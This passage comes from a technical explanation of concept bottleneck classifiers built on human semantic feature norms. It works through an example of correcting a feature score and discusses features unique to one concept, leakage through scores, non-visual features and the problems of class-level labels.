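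| Palatucci and colleagues | ratings | brain scans |
| Animals with Attributes | ratings | photographs |
| Silberer and colleagues | listing, limited to visual features | photographs |

The evidence here comes from studies that translate vectors into norm features without using those features to make a further decision, and from classifiers that use other human judgements. None of them is a concept bottleneck model trained directly on the full McRae or CSLB table, though such a model may exist.

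Many newer bottleneck models get their concepts from a language model. Researchers ask the language model how to recognise each class, and an image encoder such as CLIP scores photographs against the resulting phrases. This is much faster than a norming study and can cover classes that no norm set includes, such as dozens of species of warbler. However, several people independently thought of each feature in a norm set, while the generated phrases may have the same faults as the features that GPT-3 wrote. Asking what distinguishes each class also encourages the language model to leave out shared features, as people do.

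### A worked example with one correction

Suppose a model has to tell bicycles, motorcycles and sleds apart using three features. The first three rows below are an invented norm table, and the last row contains the scores for a photograph of a bicycle with a bag covering its pedals.

| | has wheels | has an engine | has pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| motorcycle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
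| sled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| photograph | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The decision step adds up the squared differences between the photograph's scores and each class, and picks the smallest total:

- bicycle: 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.66
- motorcycle: 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.46
- sled: 0.9² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 1.06

The model wrongly answers "motorcycle". A user who looks at the scores can see that the model has missed the pedals and change the pedals score from 0.3 to 1. The totals become 0.17 for bicycle, 1.37 for motorcycle and 1.97 for sled, so the answer changes to "bicycle", which has the lowest total.

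Correcting a feature score helps only if the norm table is also right. In the McRae norms, people listed teeth for *tiger* but not for *cat*. If a user correctly raises "has teeth" to 1 for a photograph of a cat, the scores move closer to *tiger*. A model that uses norm features this way therefore needs the missing features filled in first.

### Features that only one concept has

The example works because other things also have wheels, engines or pedals. In the norms, the features that best separate similar concepts often belong to only one concept, partly because people prefer to list what sets a thing apart. This is the main difficulty in building a bottleneck on norms, because nobody can test a detector for such a feature on a new concept.

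Suppose *kangaroo* is the only concept with the feature "has a pouch". If kangaroos are in the training data, no test concept has a pouch, so researchers can check whether a pouch detector gives false alarms, but not whether it recognises a pouch on another animal. If kangaroos are in the test data, the detector has no positive example to learn from. New photographs of kangaroos don't solve the problem, since a kangaroo detector would accept them too.

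In the study by Făgărășan and colleagues, 18.8% of the features did not occur in any training concept, so the regression gave them a weight of zero and ranked them last. A feature that belongs to only one concept had a 26% chance of being in the test set, so the 18.8% figure suggests that about 70% of McRae features belong to one concept.

The regression mistakenly placed *jar* closest to *bucket*, *strainer*, *pot* and *spatula*. Făgărășan and colleagues suggest that it had too few distinguishing features to learn that jars, unlike buckets, usually have lids. It also placed *jeans* closest to *shawl*, apparently without learning where on the body people wear each.

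Palatucci and colleagues show theoretically that how many feature scores a model can get wrong and still choose the correct class depends on how far that class is from its nearest neighbour in the feature table. If two classes differ on five yes-or-no features, a model that counts mismatches can still tell them apart after any two mistakes, but if they differ on only one, a mistake on that feature gives the wrong answer.

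Researchers can keep only the features that several concepts share and use combinations of them to tell concepts apart. A swan might be the only concept in a set that is white, swims and has a long neck, even though each of these features also belongs to other concepts. But some concepts will end up with nearly the same features, as *moose* and *buffalo* already do. Feature verification adds positive examples, although it can change what a detector has to find, as when "has a long neck" comes to include cellos.

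For visible parts, another solution is to label photographs of many kinds of things. If researchers label the lids in photographs of jars, saucepans and boxes, they can train a detector on the jars and saucepans and test it on the boxes. Good performance on the boxes would be evidence that it detects lids in general. However, researchers would have to collect new labels for the features that matter most, so the norms would supply the vocabulary but only part of the training data.

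### Information that leaks through the scores

A decision step can use small differences between scores that have nothing to do with the named features. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens using only "has wings". Both birds have wings, so correct labels for this feature wouldn't separate them. But the detector might score every crow at 0.99 and every raven at 0.97 because of some other difference between the photographs. A trained decision step could then set its boundary at 0.98 and classify every bird correctly.

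The user would see an explanation based on wings, although both birds have them. If the user corrects a raven's score from 0.97 to 1 because it clearly has wings, the model wrongly changes its answer to "crow".

The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. If a linear map computes 2,526 scores from a vector of 300 numbers, all 300 can be recovered from the scores unless the scores are unusually redundant. A linear classifier using the scores could then do anything that one using the original vector could do, so the bottleneck would restrict nothing. Partial least squares with 50 components is a narrower bottleneck, but 50 numbers can still contain a lot of information that the feature names don't describe.

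Two results above could partly reflect this. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, the similarity between the predicted features of two uses of a word correlated at 0.41 with the similarity of their dictionary senses, as did the similarity between BERT's own vectors. Similarities between the features that Făgărășan and colleagues predicted from word2vec correlated at 0.71 with human judgements of word similarity, compared with 0.75 for the original vectors. Both translations kept most of the useful information, but these correlations don't show that the score for "has feathers" reflects information about feathers.

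One way to detect leakage is to give the decision step the correct feature labels and compare its accuracy with the full model's. If the full model does better, it must be using something other than the labels. Another check is to replace the norm features with random ones and retrain the model. If accuracy hardly falls, the named features contribute little to the decisions.

Researchers can also reduce leakage by training the translation first and then leaving it unchanged. If both steps train together, the scores can come to encode extra information about the class that improves the model's answers. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes small differences, such as 0.97 versus 0.99, but also removes useful information about uncertainty. Even after rounding, the pattern of errors in a large set of scores can still identify a class.

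### Features that a photograph does not show

Norms contain many features that a photograph can't show directly, such as "tastes good", "is expensive" and "lives in ponds". An image encoder may still predict them by recognising the object, which makes the explanation of the model's classification circular. For example, the model would use "lives in ponds" to classify an image as a duck, after predicting that feature by recognising the duck.

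Limiting the table to visual features, as Silberer and colleagues did, avoids this problem but discards much of what people know about a concept. A compromise is to show users the predicted function or habitat but let only visible features affect the decision. A model that works from text has direct evidence for different features, since a sentence may state that something is expensive or tastes good.

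Even a visible feature may be absent from a given photograph. Palatucci and colleagues train the translation by replacing each example's class with that class's row in the table. If researchers do the same with photographs, every picture of a duck counts as showing webbed feet, even if the feet are under water, and every banana counts as yellow, even if it is green.

These class-level labels make a detector likely to learn the category. Suppose the training data include 1,000 photographs of ducks, and the feet are hidden in 400 of them. A perfect detector for visible webbed feet would match 600 of the labels, while a detector for ducks would match all 1,000. If few other animals in the data have webbed feet, training will favour the duck detector.

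Herbelot and Vecchi's "some" and "most" labels can identify features that vary within a class, such as colour, but they can't show whether the feet are visible in a given picture. Labelling each photograph for every feature would solve this, but it would take 2.78 million judgements for the 278 features of McRae×THINGS and 10,000 photographs.

Class-level labels also make it unclear how to correct a score. Given a photograph of a duck on a pond, a user could set "has webbed feet" to 0, because no feet are visible, or to 1, because ducks have them. Only the second choice matches the model's training labels, so users need instructions in the interface to set scores by what is true of the animal, even if the photograph doesn't show it.
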